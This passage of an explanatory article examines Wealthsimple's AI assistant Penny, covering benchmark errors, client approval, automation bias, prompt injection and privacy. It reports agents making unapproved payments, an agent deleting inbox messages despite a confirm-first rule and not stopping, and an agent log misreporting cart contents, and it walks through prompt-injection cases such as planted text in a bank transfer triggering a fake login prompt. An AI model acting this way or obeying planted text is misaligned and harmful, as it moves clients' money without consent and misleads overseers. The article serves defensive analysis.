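GPT-6.1 Sol's failures on complete assignments were concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded eight times in a row on eight of the 25 tasks and never succeeded on five others. If it had a 55% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. This is fairly good news for a company like Wealthsimple, which could test each type of request many times and release only those that work consistently.

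Many of the errors would look fine in a draft. In one task, the models had to refund a business customer and collect two fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they subtracted the fees from the refund and then charged them again. In 23 of those, the customer ended up $344.20 short. In another task, the models had to divide $40,000 among three partners. They paid out exactly $40,000 every time, so a check that only compared the total with the available cash would have passed all 32 attempts. But in 15 of them, the models overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two.

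Some models also made payments without the right permission. On nine tasks that Rupawalla examined for this, 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment did so without approval or for an amount other than the one approved. Grok 4.7 made no such payments. These models had tools that could execute payments, whereas Wealthsimple says only the client can execute Penny's drafts. If Wealthsimple's software enforces that, Penny cannot make this mistake, though it could still double a fee or divide a sum wrongly.

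The tasks behind these scores are the work of bank staff, and most are far more complicated than sending $240 to Sam. Flawed tasks can also lower a score. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the first τ-bench have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. In Rupawalla's test, GPT-6.1 Sol did much of the grading and was also one of the models tested, although Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with its verdicts on task completion about 98% of the time.

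Ryt Bank's experience is better evidence about simple payments. More than 50,000 people used its assistant in 2025, and it processed about 80,000 transactions a month. Chua and colleagues, one of whom works for the bank, report that the model produced made-up information in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly when it answered general questions. For transfers and bill payments, the bank tolerates up to 0.5%. At 80,000 transactions a month, that limit would allow about 400 faulty drafts, which customers would have to catch.

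Penny will therefore probably get simple payments right nearly all the time. The benchmarks are a better guide to how it will handle requests such as "max out my RRSP by March", which involve several accounts, rules that affect one another and facts the client has not supplied.

### What fewer steps do to trading

Even a correct draft may be for a trade the client would be better off not making. With or without Penny, a mobile trade at Wealthsimple now takes six fewer steps and 17 fewer seconds. The press release calls this "6x faster trade execution". Execution normally means filling an order in the market, but clients appear to save the 17 seconds while placing it. It would help to know which six steps Wealthsimple removed, because losing a screen that showed the total cost would make the $50,000 mistake easier, while losing a repeated confirmation would be harmless.

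The classic study of frequent trading, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), covered 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, compared with 16.4% for the average household and 17.9% for the market. Trading costs explain most of the difference. Buying a share and later selling it cost about 3% in commissions and another 1% in the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices.

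Wealthsimple and many other brokers have since dropped commissions on shares, so the same amount of trading would cost much less today. This weakens the comparison considerably, but people can still make bad trades without paying commission. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), by Barber, Odean and two colleagues, studied Robinhood, a commission-free US trading app. The shares its users bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days.

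Barber and Odean also studied what happened when trading became easier. In *Online Investors* (2002), they followed 1,607 people who switched from phone to online trading in the 1990s. These investors beat the market by more than 2% a year before the switch. Afterwards, they traded more and trailed it by more than 3% a year. Some decline was likely anyway, because people who have just done well are more inclined to start trading online, and their good luck was unlikely to last. Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence more than convenience.

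In a survey of 1,000 Wealthsimple clients aged 25 to 45 with more than $50,000 to invest, 92% felt confident managing their own portfolios, according to BetaKit's *Wealthsimple unveils advanced investing tools as it hits $100-billion milestone*. The company presented this as a sign of growing sophistication. It may be, but Barber and Odean would also expect people who trade too much to be confident.

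*Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), a report by Ontario's market regulator, the Ontario Securities Commission, describes an experiment with a simulated trading app. People who received points for buying and selling made 39% more trades than people with a plain version of the app, even though the points were worth almost nothing. People who saw a list of the most-traded shares traded those shares 14% more. The experiment did not test the effect of fewer steps, and no one has claimed that Penny awards points, but it showed that fairly small changes to an app can have a large effect on how much people trade.

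But lower costs and less effort also help people who invest steadily. Someone who puts $200 a month into an ETF and pays a $10 commission each time loses 5% of every contribution, or $120 a year. Less effort can also help people who mean to invest but keep putting it off, for whom the main danger is trading too little.

This argument supports free trades much better than it supports fast ones. The quicker process saves a person who buys once a month about three and a half minutes a year. It saves someone who makes 20 trades a day nearly six minutes every day, so the speed mostly benefits frequent traders, who are the people who should worry about Barber and Odean's results. Wealthsimple also has a commercial interest in these clients. Blake reports the company's claim that it handled more self-directed trades than any other Canadian firm in the first half of 2026, and that its clients have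 placed $24 billion in options trades since it dropped commissions on US options last year.

Penny could help people who invest steadily more than a faster order screen would. Wealthsimple says Penny will set up recurring investments, which need no further steps after the client's initial decision. The company could make those as easy as possible and still keep an extra step for options, unusually large orders and a client's fifth trade of the day.

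## What the client's approval protects against

Wealthsimple relies on the client to stop the mistakes described above, and says that only the client can hit send. Jordan Deutsch told Chouiekh that the client is "in the driver's seat". This protects clients only if Penny cannot approve its own drafts and clients notice when a draft is wrong. Wealthsimple can guarantee the first condition through software, but it can only encourage clients to pay attention.

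### Keeping the assistant away from the send button

Developers can tell a language model to ask before sending money, or they can build the app so that the model cannot send it. An instruction is easier to add, but the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

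Models can also take a harmful action when they have the information needed to avoid it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a fact on one page made the final confirmation harmful. In three versions of the test, the agent had to pass through that page. Agents running on a DeepSeek model always received the page before deciding, but they still gave the harmful confirmation in 39% to 87% of their runs.

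*ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites. After raising a concern about a payment, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases (23%). Penny does not visit websites, so this result is not an estimate of how often it would go wrong, but it is a good reason not to let a model give final approval. With an enforced approval step, those 328 payments would have been drafts waiting for a person to review, ideally with the agent's concern shown beside them.

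In a sound design, the model has a tool for creating drafts but none for executing them. A separate program on the company's servers executes a draft only after the client approves it in the logged-in app, perhaps with a fingerprint or passcode. If any field changes, the client has to approve the draft again. If the model misreads "yes, that's my brother" as consent to a payment, no money moves, because the program that executes payments takes no instructions from the chat.

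Ordinary software should also produce the approval screen directly from the saved draft. If the model describes the payment instead, the client may approve a description that doesn't match the actual payment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant believed a food-ordering agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two.

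Wealthsimple has not published how Penny enforces approval. Deutsch's statement that the user "alone" can send suggests that Penny has no tool for executing payments, and it would be strange for a financial company to build it otherwise. But a company might use the same words to describe a model that it had only instructed to wait for approval. Wealthsimple's *AI Disclosure*, last updated on 29 September 2026, does not describe the mechanism either, though it predates Penny's announcement. A published security test by an outside firm would be much better evidence than an interview.

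One approval can also cover many payments. Deutsch told TechNX that Penny helps set up recurring payments. A client who approves $500 a month authorizes $6,000 over a year, and a mistake in the draft repeats until someone notices it. Wealthsimple also says Penny will adjust a plan when the client's situation changes. Its promise that Penny completes nothing without confirmation implies that each adjustment needs a new approval, but the company has not said so explicitly. If Penny could raise the payment from $500 to $700 under the original approval, the client would no longer have sole control over how much is sent.

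### What an attentive client can and cannot catch

Approval is most useful against an action nobody requested. If a client asks about restaurant spending and a draft transfer appears, they can discard or ignore it, and the money stays where it is. With an agent that acts without approval, the client would have to notice the transfer and stop it in time.

Approval can also stop an error that is visible in the draft, such as $2,400 instead of $240, because the client knows better than any software how much they meant to send. But they still have to read the number, and they can approve Penny's completed draft without giving the amount the thought, however brief, that typing it themselves would require.

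Other errors do not appear on the screen. In the earlier RRSP example, a draft for $15,400 would show the account and amount the client expected, but not the $9,000 they had contributed at another bank. The client could read the draft carefully and still go over the limit, because they would need information it doesn't include.

Approval does little to protect a client who has been deceived. A client who believes a caller is from the tax authority wants the payment to go through, and the draft may match their request exactly. An assistant could help by asking what the payment is for or by pointing out that the recipient is new. It could also increase the risk, because a client who spends less time preparing a payment has less time to reconsider.

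Approval also does not stop a client from making a poor decision. Someone determined to put their savings into one stock will approve the order. A warning might change their mind, but the approval step is there to carry out whatever the client decides.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

The numbers here are an illustration, since Wealthsimple has published neither Penny's error rate nor the share of errors its clients catch. Suppose Penny prepares 1,000 drafts and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If clients catch 80% of the errors, 4 get through. If they catch half, 10 get through. In general:

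*Errors that get through = number of drafts × share that are wrong × share of errors that clients miss*

Halving Penny's error rate reduces uncaught errors as much as halving the share of errors that clients miss. But a more accurate assistant may make clients less careful.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Share of errors clients catch | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
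| 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 |

Clients could be slightly worse off with a more accurate Penny if they checked its work less carefully. If its error rate fell from 2% to 1% but clients went from catching 80% of errors to catching half, 5 errors in every 1,000 payments and trades would get through instead of 4.

Clients cannot catch errors that the draft does not show. If 8 of the 20 wrong drafts look fine on the screen, even perfectly attentive clients would approve those 8, so the catch rate could not reach 80%.

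Ryt Bank's error limit would allow roughly 400 faulty drafts a month. Of these, 80 would get through if customers caught 80%, and 200 if they caught half. The losses would depend on the amounts, since one mistaken $50,000 trade matters more than a hundred $10 errors. Judging Penny fairly would also require knowing how often people make mistakes when they fill in the same forms by hand.

### How carefully people review a machine's work

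Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Habituation is the loss of attention that comes with seeing the same kind of prompt repeatedly. Both could lower the share of errors that Penny's clients catch.

Yan's experiment is the closest to Penny's situation, because the participants did not work in software and the agent's actions included small purchases. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and related chores. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested ones. About a third approved $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass that they had not asked for.

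No real money was at stake, so people would probably be stricter with their own. Some participants may also have approved travel insurance because they wanted it, not because they overlooked it. But the prompts described each action in plain language and the study took about 11 minutes on average, so jargon and fatigue don't explain the result. Participants also reported a high sense of control with every approval system, including one that let through more of the unrequested actions. So Wealthsimple could not learn how well its clients review drafts by asking whether they feel in control.

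The largest recent figures come from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show carelessness, because if 98% of drafts are correct, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

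These numbers are probably too pessimistic for payments. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a dollar amount is easier to understand than a computer command. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The effect of repetition is more likely to apply to Penny, though mainly for active traders. Few clients will approve 50 payments in a month, but an active trader could approve that many orders in a day.

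The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. But it suggests that people examine a proposed plan more closely than a request to carry out one more step. Clients may therefore look closely at a draft Penny prepares for a new goal, but they probably won't give the same attention to a tenth e-Transfer to the same roommate.

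Checking a draft often means comparing a number with another source. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to do this with emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong ones. The same probably applies to payments, so if approving a draft takes one tap and correcting it takes six, some clients will let a small error go.

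A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect in that experiment. This is a reason to doubt that having money at stake makes people careful, although missing a bonus hurts less than sending savings to the wrong person. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the clients most eager to use Penny may be the least suited to checking it.

Medical studies show that it matters a lot whether the reviewer has an answer of their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. A simulated AI system gave correct ratings for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

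In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing the AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed 29 of their mistakes. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Still, people may resist bad advice better when they have already committed to an answer. A client who types "send Sam $240" has done so, unlike one who asks how much they can put into their RRSP. The client asking about their RRSP also usually knows less about tax than a radiologist knows about mammograms.

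Training does not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. A short notice in an app is unlikely to work better than a 20-hour course. Wealthsimple discloses that its AI may misunderstand context or miscalculate, and says that clients must independently verify every figure. Clients can check a $240 payment at a glance, but checking an RRSP contribution means redoing the work they wanted Penny to do.

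Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts worked on tasks suited to their field. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Clients have a stake in their own payments, and they know who Sam is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

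In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that could use a web browser. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart ended with a wrong result, compared with ten of twelve when the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These results reflect both the agent's mistakes and the employees' failure to catch them, and the sample is tiny. But the aquarium question resembles the RRSP one in that the answer is a single plausible number and checking it requires several facts and a calculation. Penny's clients will probably catch most wrong amounts in payments they specified themselves, but far fewer errors in a plan that Penny worked out for them.

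### Designs that make review more effective

Showing the recipient's registered name, where Interac supplies it, can help prevent fraud as well as mix-ups. Someone who thinks they are paying a tax bill may hesitate if they see a private individual's name. But showing the name will not stop a fraudster who has prepared an explanation for it.

A draft should also show the consequences of a transaction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear (a few cases involved both). The paper looked only at reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

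Payments are easier to describe than commands, but their descriptions can also leave out consequences. "Contribute $15,400 to RRSP" doesn't mention the possible tax penalty. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clearer whether people can reverse an action. Penny could do this by adding one line to an e-Transfer draft: "You cannot cancel this payment once it is sent."

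Better screens may help only to a limited extent, however. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the added confidence is a reason for Wealthsimple to test its approval screen with planted errors before relying on it.

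For longer tasks, an approval at the end may come too late to be useful. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted to confirm some steps along the way, although they accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate. A client who asks Penny to max out their RRSP could first confirm their remaining contribution room. A missing $9,000 is much easier to spot in that figure than in a schedule of monthly contributions that Penny calculates from it.

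Extra checks work best when they are rare. If every payment requires a second confirmation, clients will learn to tap twice. A check that appears only for a new recipient or an unusually large sum is more likely to get their attention. Wealthsimple already had some protections of this kind before Penny, according to iPhone in Canada's *Here’s Everything Wealthsimple Just Unveiled to Replace Your Bank* (2025):

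- Trusted Places requires extra verification for a large transfer made outside locations the client has marked as safe. This should help against a thief with the client's phone, but not against a wrong draft that the client approves at home.
- Verified Contacts notifies people the client trusts about large transfers. A relative might recognize a scam that the client does not, though a notice that arrives after an instant payment may be too late.
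- Custom Limits let clients raise or lower their own transfer limits. A client who never sends more than $1,000 could block the $2,400 draft without having to notice it, but smaller errors would still go through.

Wealthsimple has not said how these features will work with Penny. They apply to transfers, so it makes sense to apply them whether the client or Penny filled in the form.

Clients may not set strict rules for themselves, even when an app lets them. Some of Yan's participants could set separate rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could always allow the agent to act, never allow it, or make it ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Wealthsimple's default limits will therefore probably matter more than the ones it offers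 in a settings menu.

A delay is the most promising protection against deception, because it gives the client time to talk to someone else. Wealthsimple could, for example, hold the first payment to a recipient for a few hours if it exceeds, say, $5,000. This would hinder a fraudster who needs the money to move before the victim hangs up, but it would also inconvenience a client whose apartment deposit is due that day. Wealthsimple's recent products, such as the instant transfers of Wealthsimple Pay, mostly reduce delays.

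### How much authority other firms give their assistants

Penny has more authority than many financial assistants. Established Canadian wealth management firms have been slow to adopt virtual assistants, according to J.D. Power's *Advanced Wealth Management Apps and Websites Continue to Score Points with Customers* (2025). TD, one of Canada's largest banks, describes its assistant, Clari, as a way to find information about spending and accounts.

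PayPal says its assistant helps customers "get answers, take actions, and explore PayPal features". "Take actions" could mean anything from changing a setting to sending money, so the phrase is not good evidence that the assistant can make payments. PayPal also warns users to double-check the assistant's responses.

Scalable Capital, a German online broker, lets customers connect outside AI assistants to their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in August that customers must approve trades and savings plans before the broker executes them, and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

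| Assistant | What it can do | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| TD's Clari | Find information on spending and accounts | Make transactions separately |
| Wealthsimple's Willow | Guide clients through transfers | Complete the transfer without Willow |
| AI assistants connected to Scalable Capital | Prepare trades and savings plans, but make no payments or withdrawals | Approve each trade or plan |
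| Ryt Bank's assistant | Prepare payments | Approve, edit or decline |
| Wealthsimple's Penny, as announced | Prepare payments, transfers and trades | Approve each draft |
| PayPal Assistant | Answer questions and take unspecified "actions" | Double-check responses |

Scalable Capital's ban on payments removes a large part of the risk, since a customer may be unable to get a mistaken payment back. But it also prevents the assistant from helping with bills or transfers, which are among the main things Wealthsimple wants Penny to do.

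None of these firms clearly describes an assistant that can make payments on its own within limits the customer has set. Among Wealthsimple's plans, temporary virtual cards come closest, since a client could give an AI agent a card with a $200 limit and let it shop. That would cap the loss at $200, but the agent could still spend the money badly. In *ScamWorld*, some agents that fell for a scam had treated a spending limit as permission to pay fees the user never expected.

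## Why Penny is cut off from the internet, and what can still reach it

The client sees a draft only after Penny has prepared it. Wealthsimple also limits what Penny can read beforehand, mainly to protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an AI reads so that the AI takes it for an instruction.

### How planted text can steer an assistant

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. If someone names a calendar entry "delete everything", the calendar just displays the words. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the client's question and the records it has looked up as one stretch of text, and has to work out which parts to obey. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as information, but this doesn't always work.

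In *Prompt Injection*, an article for the Association of German Banks, Dang describes a typical case in which criminals hide instructions in a web page. When someone does something as ordinary as asking an AI to summarize the page, the AI sends them to a fake website or asks for personal information.

The harm this can do depends on what the assistant can see and do. A chatbot with no access to private records can mislead its user, but it holds little that an attacker could steal. The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants* points out that a model that can place orders is a more attractive target than one that can only summarize. Penny falls between the two. If the approval step works as described, a successful attack could produce a false draft or answer, but the client would still have to act on it.

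### What the closed environment removes

Jordan Deutsch told TechNX that Penny "lives entirely within the Wealthsimple ecosystem". This is because Wealthsimple does not want to expose the assistant to "a whole wealth of outside data that we have less control over", she said in the Canadian Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

There is good reason to keep Penny off the internet. Anyone can publish a web page, and an attacker who plants text on one doesn't need to know who will read it. An assistant that browses will eventually come across such a page. Text can enter a Wealthsimple account in fewer ways, such as through a payment, a purchase or a document the client supplies, so an attacker usually has to choose a specific client first.

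The restriction also removes a way for information to leave. To steal a client's data through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to read planted text, have access to private information, and be able to send that information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Penny has no web browser, so it can't send information out by visiting a page or filling in a form that the attacker controls.

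Information might still get out in two smaller ways. Penny could show the client a link, and the client could tap it. Wealthsimple could prevent this by stopping Penny from displaying outside links. An e-Transfer can also carry information in its message to the recipient. The client has to approve the payment, so the draft should show the message as well as the amount.

The closed environment makes Penny less useful in some ways. For example, Penny cannot look up why a share fell this morning before the client buys it. Wealthsimple could supply a market news feed, but other people write the news, so each feed would let in some of the outside text that the restriction keeps out.

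### The outside text that remains

Although Penny has no internet access, a client's account still contains text that other people wrote. Wealthsimple has not said which of this text reaches Penny's language model, but the tasks it has announced suggest several possibilities.

| Text | Who writes it | When Penny might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Message on an incoming e-Transfer | The sender | The client asks about recent deposits |
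| Merchant name on a card charge | The merchant or its payment processor | The client asks about spending |
| Invoice or other document | The business, or someone who altered the file | The client asks Penny to pay a bill |
| Transaction descriptions from a linked account | Senders and merchants at another institution | Penny checks the client's other accounts |

According to Wealthsimple's *Privacy Policy*, linking an account through Plaid or Flinks can give the company transaction information from every account the client can access with the same login. One link could therefore bring in outside text from several accounts.

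A message on an incoming transfer is probably the easiest route for an attacker, because sending one costs almost nothing and the recipient doesn't have to do anything. *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, by the security company Blue41, describes a test at an unnamed bank. Blue41 sent two euro cents to a customer account with planted text in the description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant looked up the transfer with the others and then showed a fake request to log in again.

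No money moved in that test, and an approval step for payments would not have helped, because the attack was designed to steal the customer's login. The fake request was also more believable than an ordinary scam email because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

The bank already had filters to detect planted instructions, but they missed this one because the text looked harmless by itself. Blue41 sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but its test does show one set of filters failing. Blue41 says the bank has since fixed the problem.

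Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a more serious flaw at the firm's own bank, where text from an outsider could reach the AI chatbot and take over the customer's logged-in session. The bank fixed it two days after the report. An attacker who controls the session may be able to press the approval button, unless approval requires something the session doesn't contain, such as a fingerprint or a code from the client's phone.

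Wealthsimple can reduce these risks by giving the model less to read. To answer "How much did I spend on restaurants in November?", the model needs dates, amounts and categories, but not the message a cousin attached to a transfer. The software that fetches the records could leave such messages out unless the client asks about them.

Some of Wealthsimple's software already reads text attached to transfers. iPhone in Canada reported in July that clients can add a note to a transfer so that Spend Insights categorizes it automatically. These notes are much safer than messages from strangers because the client writes them, and Penny's developers should keep the two in separate fields.

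### An invoice with the wrong payment address

Suppose a client who owns a café hires a roofer and receives an invoice for $1,860. Someone has broken into the roofer's email account and replaced the e-Transfer address on the genuine invoice with their own, leaving everything else unchanged.

The client gives Penny the invoice and asks it to pay. (Wealthsimple says Penny will pay invoices but does not say whether clients will upload them.) The model copies the company's name, the amount and the address from the invoice, and the routine checks find nothing wrong. The draft shows a payment of $1,860 to the roofing company, which the client approves because they expected a bill for that amount. Comparing the draft with the invoice would not have helped, because the two match.

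The model copied the address correctly, so this is not strictly a prompt injection. A defence against planted instructions would have nothing to detect, and a person filling in the form by hand would have made the same payment. Checking the address against a second source helps. If the client paid the roofer last year, software can compare the new address with the old one and warn of a change. If the thief uses Autodeposit, the draft may show an unfamiliar legal name. For a first payment, the client can phone the roofer at a number that did not come from the invoice.

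An invoice could also show the correct address but contain text the client can't see that leads the model to use a different one. This is a prompt injection. Here the client can catch the change by comparing the draft with the invoice, provided the draft shows the full address and not only the company's name, but few clients are likely to check.

A safer design would fill in the recipient from the client's saved contacts whenever possible. If the address comes from a document instead, the approval screen could show the label "new address, taken from the invoice". That label would help in both versions of the story, because it doesn't depend on working out whether the document can be trusted.

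### How often attacks succeed

The tests at the two banks show that these attacks are possible against real financial assistants, but neither firm reports how often they work. The best evidence on success rates comes from tests of language models in simulated settings.

An early test, *AgentDojo* (2024), included tasks in a simulated bank account. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to about 8%. Models have changed a great deal since then. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. About 5% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers achieved about a third of their goals within ten attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would produce at least one success about 40% of the time, so much of the increase comes from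 trying again.

This matters for Penny because an attacker can easily try again, or try many people once. Suppose 1,000 clients receive a transfer with planted text, and each asks Penny a question that brings up the transfer. At a success rate of 5%, Penny would prepare 50 false drafts. If clients caught 80% of those, 10 would still pay.

The 5% could be too high or too low for Penny. Newer models may resist attacks better, and a short transfer message gives an attacker less room than the documents in many tests. But Wealthsimple has not said which model Penny uses, and models differ widely in how well they resist attacks.

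Reported results for defences also need some caution, because an attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

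Restricting what a model can do protects against prompt injection more reliably than trying to recognize malicious text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that splits the work between two models. One plans the steps using only the user's request. The other reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks any use that breaks a rule. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

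Giving up seven percentage points seems reasonable for a bank, where a failed request wastes a minute of the client's time and a successful attack could cost thousands of dollars. But even CaMeL would not detect the roofer's altered invoice, because the user asked to pay the address on the document. The system would make the payment unless a rule required confirmation of new addresses.

Security specialists do not expect a complete fix for prompt injection soon. Willison (2025) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier as writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". A year later, Positive Security still described the problem as unsolved. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The S in LLM stands for security* makes the same point. If they are right, Wealthsimple's decision to keep Penny off the internet makes sense, because this protection does not rely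 on the model to recognize an attack.

### Whose model Penny uses

Wealthsimple has not said which company supplies Penny's language model, or whether it runs one itself. Its AI disclosure says only that "third-party AI service providers" may process clients' data. The planned connections to ChatGPT and Claude do not show whose model Penny uses, because they will let clients use outside assistants and need not involve Penny's own model.

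Wealthsimple's history reveals little about which model Penny uses, since the company has changed suppliers before. Investment Executive reported that Wealthsimple built its first customer support chatbot with open-source software, then switched to a service from the company Ada and later to one from Decagon. The Logic reported that it adapted Meta's Llama-3 model for an internal tool that sorted customer calls by topic. Sam Talasila, then its head of large language models, said the company wanted "to remain flexible". Penny may therefore use several models, or switch from one to another without clients noticing.

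Other companies disclose which models their assistants use. Origin's *What LLMs does AI Advisor use* names three models behind the personal finance app's assistant, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and explains what each one does. If Wealthsimple did the same, outsiders could look up how well Penny's model had resisted prompt injection in published tests. Disclosure might also help attackers slightly, but probably not enough to justify secrecy, since they can try the same attack on several models.

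### Where conversations go and who can use them

A closed environment limits what Penny can reach, but clients' data may still leave Wealthsimple's computers. If another company runs the model, that company has to receive the client's question and any account records needed to answer it.

Wealthsimple's policy allows service providers to keep and process personal information in the United States or other countries, where local courts and authorities may be able to obtain it. The current version took effect on 22 October 2026, two weeks before the announcement. It covers AI-powered "chat assistants" generally, but does not mention Penny or specify where Penny's data will go.

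The company records and stores conversations with its AI services. It does not specify how long it keeps them, only that it keeps personal information no longer than necessary for its stated purposes or legal requirements. A client who asks Penny about a debt in December 2026 cannot tell from this whether the conversation will still exist in 2030.

Wealthsimple may also use the conversations to train AI. Its privacy policy refers to "AI training purposes", while the AI disclosure says only "training purposes", which could mean training support staff. The policy also says that outside providers process data to "improve AI functionality" on Wealthsimple's behalf. This might mean adjusting Wealthsimple's own assistant, or it might include training a supplier's general model. Wealthsimple says it requires providers to use the information only for authorized purposes, but does not list them.

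Neither Wealthsimple's privacy policy nor its AI disclosure offers a way to opt out of AI training. The policy refers clients to the disclosure for their "choices" about AI, but the disclosure contains none. It does advise clients to share only what a request requires and never to enter passwords or security codes. That advice is sensible, but it gives clients no control over the account records Penny looks up. Wealthsimple could still add an opt-out setting when it releases Penny widely. Until it does, clients can be sure of keeping their conversations out of training only by not using Penny.

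### The 2025 data breach

Clients also have to consider whether Wealthsimple can keep the stored information safe. On 30 August 2025 the company detected a breach that exposed some clients' personal data. Wealthsimple's *An Important Security Update For Our Clients* attributes the breach to a compromised software package written by "a trusted third party". The company says it contained the breach within a few hours and had, by 5 September, emailed everyone affected.

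The breach exposed contact details, government identification, account numbers, dates of birth and Social Insurance Numbers, which Canadians use for work and taxes. The intruders did not obtain passwords or money. Wealthsimple said the breach affected less than 1% of its clients, and told BetaKit the number was "significantly fewer" than that. It had about 3 million clients at the time, so fewer than 30,000 were affected, according to BetaKit's *SINs among customer data accessed in Wealthsimple security breach*. The company did not name the supplier. It notified regulators and offered affected clients two years of credit monitoring, along with identity theft protection and insurance.

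This breach happened more than a year before Penny was announced and had nothing to do with prompt injection. Keeping an assistant off the internet would not have prevented it, because the weakness was in software that Wealthsimple had installed. Penny will add to what a similar breach could expose, because clients may tell an assistant things their bank records don't show, such as that a payment to a law firm was for a divorce they are planning.

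After the breach, Wealthsimple warned clients about impersonators and said it would never ask them to move money. That simple rule becomes harder to apply once the app presents transfers for approval. A better rule for clients who use Penny would be to reject any transfer they did not request and to contact support if Penny asks for a password.

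## Outside AI agents and the banks that block them

Penny doesn't need a client's password because Wealthsimple already holds the account. An outside agent, run by another company, usually logs in over the internet with the client's username and password. Canada's big banks object to this. Wealthsimple also objects to agents using clients' passwords, but it still wants to give some outside agents access.

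### How an outside agent gets into an account

The best-known outside agent is Muse, from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta says Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that also holds the user's data.

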